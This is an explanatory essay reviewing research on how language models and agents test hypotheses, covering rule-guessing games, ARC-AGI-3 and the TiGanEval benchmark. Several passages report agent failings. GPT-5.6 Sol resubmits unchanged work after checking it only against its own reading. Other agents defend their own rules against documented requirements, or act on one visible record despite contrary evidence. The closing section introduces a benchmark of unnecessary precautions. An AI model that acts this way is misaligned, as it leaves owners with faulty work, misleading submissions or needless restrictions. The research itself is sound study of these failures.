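The model had the most trouble after a guess was rejected. "Tangible physical objects" was too broad, so the model needed a positive test, such as three natural objects, but it turned to syllables instead. It tried apple, mountain and table, and the "no" meant that at least one ordinary physical object broke the rule, but the model took the answer only as evidence about syllables. Later it guessed "man-made parts of engineered systems", which was close to the answer, and after being told this was wrong it started looking at spelling.

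The test in the last row refuted the hypothesis, since the answer was "yes" even though neither "chair" nor "car" contains an "o". The model then wrote that all three words contain an "o" and offered that as its guess. Nine of its 14 tests in this game counted as negative, so a shortage of negative tests does not explain the loss.

The wider figures are consistent with these two examples. The share of GPT-5.2-Chat's hypotheses that partly overlapped with the rule was 27 percentage points higher in the games it lost than in those it won. In 92% of its lost games, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their letters or syllables. This may be more a result of being stuck than a cause. A lost game lasts 20 turns, while its wins took fewer than six on average, so it had far more time in its losses to run out of sensible ideas.

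### Whether negative tests cause success

Both studies used rules that make positive testing look bad. FalsifyBench did so deliberately, by drawing its examples from a category inside the target. In *Failing to Falsify*, 13 of the 16 rules allow more than a tenth of all possible triples, and "at least one odd" allows seven in eight. A model that starts with a specific pattern will usually guess a rule that excludes much of what such a broad rule allows. Positive testing could have helped if the hidden rules had been narrower than the models' guesses, as in Klayman and Ha's examples.

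The difficulty of the rules may also explain the correlation. In FalsifyBench, most models found the hardest rule, "artifact", in 30% of games or fewer, and models also ran the highest share of positive tests in games with that rule. The category includes warships, blankets and guitars, so both the rule and a good test for it may be hard to think of. The regression accounts for differences between models but not between rules, so some of the apparent effect of positive testing could come from how hard the rules are.

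Isolating the cause requires changing how a model tests its hypotheses while keeping their source the same. *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning* (Chari and Pattanaik, 2026) did this with twelve rules about the numbers from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed candidate rules as short programs, and a separate procedure chose which number to test next. One version of the procedure used positive testing, choosing numbers that fit the leading candidate. Another chose the number whose answer was expected to most reduce uncertainty among the candidates, and a third chose at random.

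For the rule "powers of 2", positive testing needed two tests and the information-seeking version needed five. For "multiples of 3 or 7", the information-seeking version needed eight, while positive testing had not produced a final answer after 50. Positive testing needed fewer tests on all four simple rules, and the information-seeking version needed fewer on all four rules of medium difficulty. Neither found the rule "one less than a prime".

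Chari and Pattanaik attribute the result on simple rules to the limits of the hypothesis generator. A highly informative answer can eliminate most of the current candidates at once, and Gemini then has to generate new ones that fit data that are hard to describe. It often produced programs that were invalid or too specific. Positive tests avoided this by keeping the data easy to describe. However, random testing did at least as well as positive testing on all four simple rules, so the advantage may not be specific to positive tests. Chari and Pattanaik also report only one count per rule and method, so small differences mean little. Still, the experiment is evidence that testing strategy affects the outcome, in a direction that depends on the rule.

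To control which hypotheses a model considers, *Failing to Falsify* gave three Qwen3 models a list of rules that fitted the starting triple and told them that all were equally likely. Models that ran more negative tests still tended to do better, though the correlation was modest (0.34). Having the list made a much larger difference. With only four tests per game, the models found the rule 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 21% to 41% in the main experiment. Choosing from a list is much easier, since four yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish sixteen possibilities, but the gap suggests that many failures in the main experiment came from models never thinking of the right rule.

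A more direct measure is how much information a test could give the model, whatever answer the model expects. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) uses this measure in a game where players work out a hidden rule about pictures of coloured blocks, such as "an odd number of pieces". An agent built on GPT-5-Mini won 44.5% of the games, while people won 73.3% of the subset they played. The pictures the agent designed as tests gave almost no information about which rule was right. Agents could also label pictures correctly without finding the rule.

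### Stated hypotheses and working hypotheses

All these counts of positive tests assume that the hypothesis a model states is the one it is testing. *Failing to Falsify* checked this by asking Qwen3-8B to redo 100 of its guesses ten times each, from the same point in the game. The new guesses agreed with the original 82% of the time. That is fairly stable, but where the guesses differed, the change could have affected whether the next test counted as positive or negative.

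Even when a model's stated guess stays the same, it could be testing a different one. In *Failing to Falsify*, a model states its guess on one turn and chooses a triple to test on the next, and the researchers remove its written reasoning in between. A reasoning model may therefore work out a new guess before choosing the triple. If so, Qwen3-32B's ratio of 0.14 describes how its tests relate to its last stated guess, and only indirectly how it searches.

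FalsifyBench reduces this gap by asking the model for its hypothesis and test together. Its judge then infers from the model's explanation whether the model expects the items to fit. The test of chair, car and computer counted as negative, but the model's next message suggests it thought all three words contained an "o". If so, it was attempting a positive test and made a spelling mistake.

### When to commit to a guess

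A model also has to decide when to stop testing. David Louapre studied this with a benchmark published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The benchmark is based on Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s in which players work out a secret rule about which cards they may play. On each turn, the model plays a card, learns whether the rule allows it, states its best guess at the rule and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It can also make the guess official. The model loses one point for each turn it delays and two for each wrong official guess.

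Suppose the model's guess has a probability *p* of being right. Making it official now saves a point if it is right and loses two if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile when

$$p > 2(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Fifteen models played 78 rounds each and were usually far too confident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Most compensated by rarely making a guess official when their confidence was below 80%, a stricter threshold than the formula requires of a player whose confidence is accurate.

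GPT-5.2 Pro waited too long to commit to its guesses. Its confidence was close to its actual accuracy, and it eventually solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but it came fifth on points. On average, it had the right rule for 4.6 turns before committing to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 committed quickly and lost points on wrong guesses.

The 20% figure counts turns, so it overstates how often a model ends a round wrong. A model that holds the same wrong rule for ten turns at 80% confidence adds ten errors, while a model that finds the right rule usually commits within a turn or so, which ends the round. Counting turns also makes GPT-5.2 Pro look better, because each turn it waits after finding the right rule adds another correct answer.

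Some of the models' wrong rules in Louapre's study were ones that positive tests cannot expose, though Louapre did not measure whether models preferred cards that fitted their guess. In one round, the rule was that ranks come in pairs, such as two nines followed by two sevens. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked that out but wrongly added that the first card of each pair must be a spade and the second a diamond. The real rule allowed every card that this version allowed, so playing by it could not reveal that the suits didn't matter.

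### Newer models and longer tasks

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. Newer models have been tested on different tasks but show some of the same difficulties. *Witness* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 on puzzle games with hidden rules. The model scored 97.8 when told the rules, 34.1 points higher than with a prompt of the same length that gave only general advice about observing and testing hypotheses. It solved every level once it knew the rules, so its main difficulty had been finding them.

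Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested whether a wrong suggestion affects how models look for evidence. An agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of invented documents, some of which supported a wrong answer. In some runs, the user first suggested that wrong answer. The suggestion reduced accuracy by 43.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or the older Sonnet 4.6, so age alone does not explain the difference.

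The two GPT-5.6 models went wrong mainly because they didn't find the documents that contradicted the user's suggestion. When they opened one, they seldom stuck with the suggested answer. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened such a document, but in 45% of those cases it still gave the user's wrong suggestion as its answer.

An agent's search can be one-sided for reasons other than a preference for confirming evidence. The search tool matches words, so a query that includes the suggested name will mostly return documents about that name. The agent may also trust the user. Xiao and Yu note that their experiment can't separate these explanations, which would need different remedies.

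Longer research tasks give agents more chances to ignore a result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined records of agents doing scientific work. In 68% of the records, the agent gathered evidence but did not use it, and in only 26% did the agent revise a belief because a result had refuted it. The 68% figure is more worrying, because even an informative test cannot correct an agent that ignores the result. The 26% figure is hard to judge alone, because an agent whose first idea is right has nothing to revise.

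## Finding the goal of a game that has no instructions

An agent playing Wason's game knows it is looking for a rule about three numbers, and it gets an answer after every test. In *ARC-AGI-3* games, the agent doesn't know what kind of goal to look for, and most moves give no sign of whether it is getting closer. It has to work out what counts as winning while it is still learning what the controls do. In March 2026 the leading language models scored below 1% on these games. By September one model was winning nearly all of them, usually in fewer moves than a typical person.

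### The games and their scoring

Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys, clicks on a cell or, in some games, undoes the last move. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A level ends as soon as the player meets its winning condition. Every game has at least six levels, and the later ones build on what the player learned in the earlier ones.

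The designers wanted players to rely on basic ideas about objects, space and simple physics, so they left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They made the first level of each game easy, and random moves sometimes win it. They tested the later levels with a million random moves to check that luck alone would not win. Winning a later level is therefore much better evidence of understanding than winning the first.

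The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. Thinking time doesn't count, but every exploratory click does, so an agent that tries everything may win and still score badly.

### Three ways to miss the goal

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of games played by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The foundation's staff wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not reveal its reasoning in the scored runs, so the analysis of that model relies on separate runs in which it was encouraged to explain itself. It may have played differently in those runs.

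In the most common failure, the agent correctly noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general conclusion, or none. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture at the top left of the screen. By the fourth move Opus had identified a key that turned the container, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero. It may not have recognised the picture as the target, and without a target a player has no reason to turn the container one way rather than another.

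In cn04, Opus adopted the wrong goal. By move 23 it had discovered the right method, which was to rotate a shape and then put it in place. But it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, which the game did not require, and mistook changes in the top row of the screen for progress.

GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, the arcade game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) gives a simplified description of ls20, in which the player visits a device that rotates a key until its shape matches a door, then goes to the door. An agent that expects Breakout has no reason to test whether a shape on the screen is a key. Agents draw their first guesses from familiar patterns, and here a slight visual resemblance led the model to assume an entire game, including its goal. The models also compared the games to Tetris, Pong, Frogger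 and several others.

A model can also win a level on a mistaken theory. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus won the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported the character it was controlling. The click probably switched control to the other character, since ARC Prize credits GPT-5.5 with recognising that the player could switch. Opus could win the first level without understanding this, but the second required it to match shapes and push things. By then Opus had turned its theory into "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered.

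As predicted, an early success seems to have entrenched a wrong guess. One replay can't establish that, because nobody knows whether Opus would have dropped its theory sooner if it had lost. But the win was poor evidence for the theory, which is why ARC Prize recommends checking why an agent won before carrying the lesson forward.

The two models' mistakes need different fixes. Opus tended to settle on a theory too early and act on it, so it needed tests that could prove the theory wrong. GPT-5.5 often had the right idea but didn't settle on it, so more doubt would not have helped. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, it described the mirror effect but kept suggesting the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

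### What a better memory changed

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports results for one model in two harnesses, neither of which reveals the goal of a game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work.

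| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing roughly 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, so it excludes anyone who got stuck.

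The same model played the same games far better when it kept more of its earlier work, so much of its shortfall in the Standard harness can't have come from an inability to infer goals. It improved even with effort set to "none", where there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve. The fuller record of earlier moves therefore probably accounts for much of that gain.

Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, found more direct signs of forgetting in Astra's public replays. In the Standard harness, the model correctly recognised how some part of a game worked 221 times, but later drifted away from that understanding in 55 of those cases, or about 25%. With the Provider Adapter, it did so in 4 of 132 cases, or 3%. The second figure may be too low, because the Adapter's replays show much less of the model's reasoning, which makes lapses harder to spot.

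Other developers saw similar gains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82, the painting game, when given preserved reasoning and condensed conversations. No leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% alone and 100% inside the company's own agent system, though that system changed more than the model's memory.

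Memory was only part of the problem. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% in the standard harness and Astra scored 62.7% in it a few months later, so the newer model was much better at something besides using preserved reasoning. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) therefore gives the harness too much credit. Part of Astra's improvement may be better note-taking, since ARC Prize found its notes unusually precise and compact. But Opus lost ka59 because it remembered a mistaken theory of the click and applied it on the next level, and a better memory would have preserved that mistake.

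Memory is also hard to separate from inference in a game like this. The evidence for a goal may be spread over hundreds of moves, and a player that has lost half of it will infer badly however well it reasons. The Adapter's results show that Astra can find these goals when it has the evidence at hand, but they don't show how well a model with a perfect record of the game would do if it were bad at deciding what to try.

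ARC Prize's results of December 4 show the same gap in newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%.

### Three full cups and no win

OPINE-World, the system built by Courtis and colleagues, gives a closer view of how an agent rejects a goal. It runs Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% by itself, and raised its score to 78.4% on the 25 public games. The system keeps a record of every move, notes in ordinary language, and a program that predicts what each action will do. It also writes its current guess at the goal as a program, *H*, which has to agree with everything that has happened so far. If *s*ₖ is the state before move *k*, *a*ₖ is the move, and *r*ₖ is 1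 when the move wins a level and 0 otherwise, then after *t* moves

$$H(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) = r_k \quad \text{for every } k < t$$

Before the first win, every *r*ₖ is zero, so this condition excludes only goals that the agent has already reached without winning. A thousand aimless moves may therefore exclude very few goals. The quickest way to test a goal is to try to achieve it, which Courtis and colleagues call "goal-directed falsification". The agent plans a route to a state that should win and follows it. If the level doesn't end, the agent learns that it was wrong about the goal or about how to reach it.

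In the game sp80, the agent thought it had to fill three cups. It selected a bar, moved it up and fired, and all three cups filled at once, but the level didn't end. This could have been because the cups weren't really full or because the agent had run out of moves. The agent checked the screen image, which showed three full cups, and the move counter, which showed about 84 moves left. It then wrote in its log that "'all cups filled' is NOT the win condition".

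This positive test refuted the hypothesis but left open whether full cups were irrelevant or whether the game required them along with something else. The system ended with a score of 100% on sp80.

An agent can reject a goal and still get stuck if it can't think of another. Courtis and colleagues also ran the system without its tallies of how each kind of object had responded to each action. The system normally uses these tallies to look for effects it has seldom tested or can't yet explain. Without them, it spent hundreds of moves in cn04 arranging the same shapes. At move 928 it noted that one arrangement had been "FALSIFIED", but by move 972 it had docked the pieces in much the same way again, even though the failure was in its notes.

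Across all 25 games, removing the tallies reduced the score from 78.4% to 58.2% and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. Both versions kept a full record of past moves, so the difference is evidence that deciding what to explore matters in addition to memory. When the researchers cut the budget to 400 moves per game, the full system scored 66% and the version without tallies scored 53%. Adding random exploration to the version without tallies, by replacing a tenth of its plans with moves towards random objects, lowered its score to 39%.

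### How people and models correct themselves

Replays of human games record what people did but not why. Someone who keeps pushing a block may be experimenting, carrying out a plan or repeating a mistake. Liu, Warrier and colleagues therefore paid people to think aloud while playing the 25 public games. They collected 144 recordings from 64 people and compared them with 250 published runs by language models. Most of their comparisons use the 119 runs in which a model won with the help of OPINE-World or one of two other systems, VISTA and Schema.

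People and models often gathered information while pursuing a goal. Among people's actions, 47% only pursued a goal, 9% only gathered information and 28% did both. For models, the shares were 57%, 12% and 31%. For example, one person playing the game cn04 tried to connect two shapes just to "see what happens", which tested an idea about the goal and might also have achieved it.

| Why the player sought information | People | Models |
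|---|---|---|
| To test a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| To explore without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| To investigate a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| For several of these reasons | 0.1% | 35.5% |

Hypothesis testing was equally common in both groups. People seem to have explored much more without a particular idea in mind, but that difference is uncertain because more than a third of the models' information-seeking had mixed purposes (last row), and some of it may have included open exploration. It is safer to conclude that people explored more often without also testing an idea.

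The researchers recorded 57 occasions on which people had not worked out the goal of a level, and 83 in the smaller set of model runs. The models had possible goals in mind on 79 of the 83 occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. In ar25, a model using Schema wrote that it didn't know the goal, then considered aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, and used the game's responses to decide.

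Successful players also used analogies, so comparing the game to Breakout was not in itself GPT-5.5's mistake. Comparisons with something outside the game appeared in 26% of the human runs and 22% of the successful model runs. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games, tried it, and dropped the idea when it didn't behave like one.

People stated 15 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 11 of them (73%). The models stated 593 and corrected 451 (76%). The rates are similar, although 15 cases are too few for a close comparison. The difference in totals is probably weak evidence of who made more mistakes, because models write their beliefs into notes and code, where errors are easy to find, while people leave many of theirs unspoken.

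Liu, Warrier and colleagues kept only the human runs that ended in success. They left out any game in which the person gave up or reached the 60-minute limit, and anyone who couldn't finish a practice game in ten minutes never started. The model figures on correction also come from successful runs. Both rates therefore exclude people and models who held on to a wrong belief until they lost, so correction is probably less common among players in general.

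The models won their games despite 142 wrong conclusions with no correction on record. Some may have concerned details that never mattered, and the models may have corrected others without recording it. Still, completing a whole game doesn't prove that a player understood it, just as winning the first level of ka59 didn't.

### Why these games make correction easier

The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If having three full cups doesn't win the game, the agent doesn't need to repeat the attempt to rule out chance. People in Gorman's experiments protected bad hypotheses by blaming errors in the feedback, but a player of these games has little reason to do that. If an action seems to produce different results at different times, the player has overlooked something, and OPINE-World uses such inconsistencies to decide what to investigate.

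A player can also recover from a wrong guess about the goal. Resetting a level restores its starting position, and some games let the player undo a single move. A failed attempt uses up actions but does no lasting damage, so an agent can test a goal it is unsure of by acting on it. At least two people without special training have solved each game, so the goal can always be discovered.

Most importantly, the game shows when the agent has won. An agent that has missed a requirement finds out as soon as it has done everything it thinks necessary and the level continues. In ordinary work, the same mistake may go unnoticed for months. New levels then expose some of the wrong theories that earlier wins had not ruled out. For example, the second level of ka59 required moves that Opus's theory could not explain.

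A win signal is less useful for ruling out needless restrictions, because a player that obeys them still wins. If it wrongly believes that it must touch every wall before going to the door, it just makes a few extra moves. These may lower its score, but it can't tell from the score which moves were unnecessary.

ARC Prize acknowledges that fixed rules and closed-ended goals make the games unlike much of the real world. Many work tasks have no win signal. When an agent files the last paid bill, nothing on the screen changes to show that the train receipts belong in the folder too.

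## Working out what an instruction leaves out

An online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks a coding agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". But the shop's request logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice.

Liu and colleagues use this case in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* to introduce outcome alignment, which means delivering what a task needs when the instruction covers only part of it. Someone who asks for their phone to be silenced during a medical appointment knows about emergency calls but doesn't mention them. The shop owner doesn't know that double charges are a risk, so the agent has to find that risk in the logs because asking the owner wouldn't reveal it.

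### Whose requirements?

The true requirements are a set *R* = {*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ}, and the work succeeds only if it meets all of them. In the payment case, one requirement is that a payment can recover from a timeout, and another is that no order is charged twice. The owner has a partial and possibly mistaken version, R̃ₖ, where *k* counts the rounds of work. The owner gives this version in the instruction, and at first it includes only the retry. The agent has its own estimate, R̂ₜ, which changes with each step *t* and plays the same role as the hypothesis H.

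The agent's estimate can improve in two ways. In the first, the agent investigates for itself:

$$(h_t,\ \hat R_t)\ \xrightarrow{\ \pi\ }\ (a_t,\ \hat R_{t+1})$$

The agent's policy π takes the history *h*ₜ of actions and observations so far, along with the current estimate of the success criteria, and produces the next action *a*ₜ and a new estimate. For example, the agent may open the payment log and add "charge each order once" to that estimate before it delivers anything.

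The second way goes through the owner:

$$(\tilde R_k,\ \omega_k)\ \xrightarrow{\ \mu\ }\ (i_{k+1},\ \tilde R_{k+1})$$

Here ωₖ is a visible consequence of faulty work, such as a customer being charged twice. The owner, modelled by μ, learns from this consequence and writes the next instruction, *i*ₖ₊₁, so the agent learns of the requirement only after it has done the damage.

An agent that follows instructions literally keeps its estimate of the reward, R̂ₜ, equal to the stated reward, R̃ₖ, so it can never understand the task better than its owner does. An agent can instead treat the instruction as evidence of what the owner wants, as inverse reward design does with a written reward function. This second agent can also inspect the project.

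### How the benchmark separates inference from skill

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark called TiGanEval from 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, each with five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of the five in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. The agent can discover the rest in the project. AI agents made these tasks from fully specified ones. Human experts then tried the tasks and repaired any in which the evidence didn't settle the required behaviour or a file revealed it directly.

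| Condition | Opening instruction | How the agent should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Partial | As the complete specification, inferring nothing more |
| Partial | Partial | As evidence from an owner who may be wrong about causes |
| Full | All five requirements | As in the partial condition |

The difference between the literal and partial conditions measures what trying to infer the missing information adds. The difference between the partial and full conditions measures the effect of not having that information. This second comparison is needed because a model that fails in both conditions may lack the skill to do the work.

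Agents given a partial instruction could deliver their work up to four times. After each failed delivery, GPT-5.6 Terra, playing the owner, observed one consequence of the failure and wrote a new message. Agents given the full instruction could deliver only once. The score is the percentage of the five requirements met, and success means meeting all of them.

### What the models missed

The table gives results in percent for the eight strongest models. The middle columns show the partial condition, and all figures are for the first delivery unless the heading gives another.

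| Model | Score, literal | Score, partial | Success, partial | Success, partial, by fourth delivery | Success, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 49 | 11 | 30 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 | 51 | 5 | 28 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 42 | 3 | 23 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 69 | 22 | 59 | 75 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 48 | 69 | 28 | 63 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 50 | 66 | 25 | 61 | 81 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | 58 | 11 | 31 | 78 |
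| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 31 | 55 | 19 | 45 | 83 |

On the first delivery, success was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. This gap makes the models look worse at inference than they are, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. Kimi K3 met 69% of the requirements but met all five only 22% of the time. If it had met each requirement independently with a 69% probability, it would have met all five about 15% of the time.

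Treating the instruction as evidence of the requirements raised the score of the first delivery by 16 to 34 points over literal execution. For six of the eight models, the first delivery in the partial condition scored within four points of the fourth delivery in the literal condition, so trying to infer the requirements helped about as much as three rounds of complaints from the owner.

Feedback helped, but after four deliveries success was still 16 to 47 points below the level the same models reached in one delivery with the full instruction. By the next delivery, agents had met 37% to 59% of the requirements the owner complained about. They met at most 18% of the remaining requirements before the owner mentioned them.

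Feedback falls short partly because a complaint describes an incident, and the agent still has to work out the rule behind it. In one task, the owner complains that a program finished reading a response without releasing its network connection. The program actually has to release the connection whether the reading finishes, fails or stops halfway, and must never read from a response after closing it. An agent may fix only the case in the complaint and then test that same case. The test passes, but it can't show that the agent's guess at the rule is too narrow, because it checks only a case the guess already covers.

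Liu and colleagues follow several models through one task, a program that checks each night whether a company's computer services still have their approved settings. GPT-5.6 Luna's first delivery met only the requirement stated in the instruction. The owner complained that one continuing problem was listed several times. Luna then found and adopted the project's definition of a record. This removed the duplicates and also met a requirement nobody had mentioned, about when a problem counts as resolved. Luna met all five requirements by its fourth delivery.

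GPT-5.6 Sol met two of the five at first and never improved. It removed the symptom the owner had described, but another symptom of the same mistake appeared. It then checked its work against its own interpretation and twice resubmitted it unchanged.

### Research tasks and silent mistakes

The models had more trouble inferring the requirements of research tasks than of software tasks. With the partial instruction, their first deliveries reached 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks, but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. With four deliveries, they reached 87% on software and 57% on research.

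Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the mistakes show up. When software breaks an unstated requirement, replaying a recorded case usually prints the violation. In research tasks, unstated requirements tend to concern which range of values to measure, which comparison to include or what budget to stay within. A program that omits a necessary comparison still finishes and produces a table of results, so the agent can learn of the omission only by reading the project's records.

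This fits the earlier prediction that missed requirements persist when breaking them causes no visible failure. But the research tasks were also harder in other ways, which could explain part of the result. Even with every requirement written down, the models succeeded on 49% of the research tasks on average, compared with 89% of the software tasks. Comparing each model with its own full-instruction score removes some of that difference, but perhaps not all of it.

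### Planning first

An agent might miss requirements because it starts editing too soon. To test this, Liu and colleagues made three models investigate and write a plan before they could change any files. While planning, the models could still read everything, run experiments and question the owner.

None of the three models succeeded more often with planning. Luna's success rate stayed at 3.1%, Kimi K3's fell from 21.9% to 17.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 25.0% to 21.9%. The two declines are only three tasks and two tasks, but both models' scores also fell by more than 11 points. Luna's score rose by 4.3 points, which may be chance, since its average over three repeated runs without planning was nearly as high.

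The agents often stopped exploring too early and wrote a plan that covered only some of the requirements. The second phase may have made this worse, because its prompt included the instruction to make the edits in the plan but not the earlier reminder that the owner's messages are evidence. A planning phase gives an agent time to look for requirements, but it can also commit the agent to an incomplete list of them.

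### Failing to test and failing to use a result

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed episodes from the partial condition and assigned each a main cause. The last column below sorts these causes by whether the agent lacked a result or had one and didn't act on it.

| What went wrong | Share | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The agent defended its own rule against one the project documented | 25% | Using evidence |
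| The agent's own run printed a violation, but it never fixed the problem | 21% | Using evidence |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11% | Partly testing, partly using evidence |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10% | Using evidence |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5% | Testing |
| A repair broke a requirement the agent had already met | 4% | Neither |
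| The agent broke down, for example by repeating the same call | 24% | Neither |

At least 56 of the 100 agents failed to use evidence they already had, and only five failed purely for lack of a test. The 25% who defended their own rule come closest to confirmation bias in the ordinary sense, because they kept their guess across several deliveries while the project contradicted it. The 21% who had already run a test that exposed the mistake are harder to explain that way. They may have overlooked one line in a long printout, or seen it and not connected it with the task. Either way, a better choice of test would not have helped them.

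The breakdowns came mostly from small models. Four of the twelve models in the benchmark were small open ones, and 14 of their 18 audited failures (78%) were breakdowns, compared with 12% of audited failures among the eight stronger models.

TiGanEval includes no Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model, and a simpler experiment suggests that newer models use contrary evidence better. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things such as cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation. The search displayed one matching reservation but reported a total of two. On tasks like this, 36 older agents acted on the visible record in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when the search displayed both records. Most could report the total when asked, so many had noticed the evidence and acted anyway.

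Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always opened the second record and never acted without settling which one the user meant. This is an improvement, but the task is much easier than TiGanEval's, where the evidence may be spread across several files and the problem can't be seen from any single number. Even these models went ahead in at least 93% of runs when the search returned only the first match and didn't indicate that there was another.

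### How often real instructions are incomplete

Real instructions often leave out requirements too. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, developers corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent's work after about half of their prompts, while the agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

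Liu and colleagues randomly sampled 100 of these sessions. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out a requirement that later proved necessary. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that developers added later.

That 52% includes requirements the agent could have inferred only from errors and results that came up during the work. The annotators also knew what the developer later asked for, which makes a requirement easier to spot. They judged that nearly half of the added requirements could not be discovered from the project at all. TiGanEval deliberately excludes such requirements.

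The sessions aren't typical of all software work because they come from early adopters who published their logs. Baumann and colleagues also note that sessions may be missing if the developer abandoned the results.

### Objections to the benchmark

TiGanEval's owners are simulated. To check their consistency, Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of the owners' messages five times each, and 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the owner had observed and nothing more. This shows that the simulation is consistent, but not that it behaves like a real person. A real owner might mention an important detail in passing or recognise a requirement when the agent asks about it, so real feedback might work better. The results for the first delivery depend less on the simulation, because the opening instructions were fixed in advance.

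Newer models also score lower when simulated users put requests in their own words. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, tasks to carry out in a web browser. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% when a simulated user reworded those instructions. But a lower score with a vaguer instruction doesn't always mean that the agent failed to infer something. In about 60% of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned and got it wrong. In another 11%, it stopped because the user had asked it to, and the checker counted that as a failure.

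The designers also chose which requirements to leave out. No opening instruction states more than two of the five requirements, whereas 44% of the sampled real instructions left out nothing important. The loss of 53 to 67 points is therefore not an estimate of how often agents fail in everyday work. Liu and colleagues compare each model's performance with its own performance when given full information, not with people's, so it isn't clear how many of these requirements an experienced engineer would have found.

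*AfterVibe* (2026), a study of written specifications for coding agents, found that agents pick up naming conventions, module structure and build settings from a project without being told. It concludes that a specification mainly needs to state decisions that an agent can't work out from the project. TiGanEval's requirements are discoverable in principle, but general knowledge of how software projects work helps less with them because they are often specific to one project. For example, an agent may have to work out whether a problem that returns should get a new entry in a list.

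### Adding things nobody wanted

TiGanEval scores only its five requirements, so an agent that meets all five and adds ten unwanted features still gets full marks. The gain of 16 to 34 points from inferring requirements therefore includes no penalty for inferring too many.

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures one kind of addition, unnecessary precautions. It uses 200 pairs of coding tasks, and the two versions in each pair differ by a single fact. For example, one version might show that a file can easily be regenerated, which makes a backup pointless. The tasks never include an order such as "do not make backups", so the agent has to infer this from the fact.

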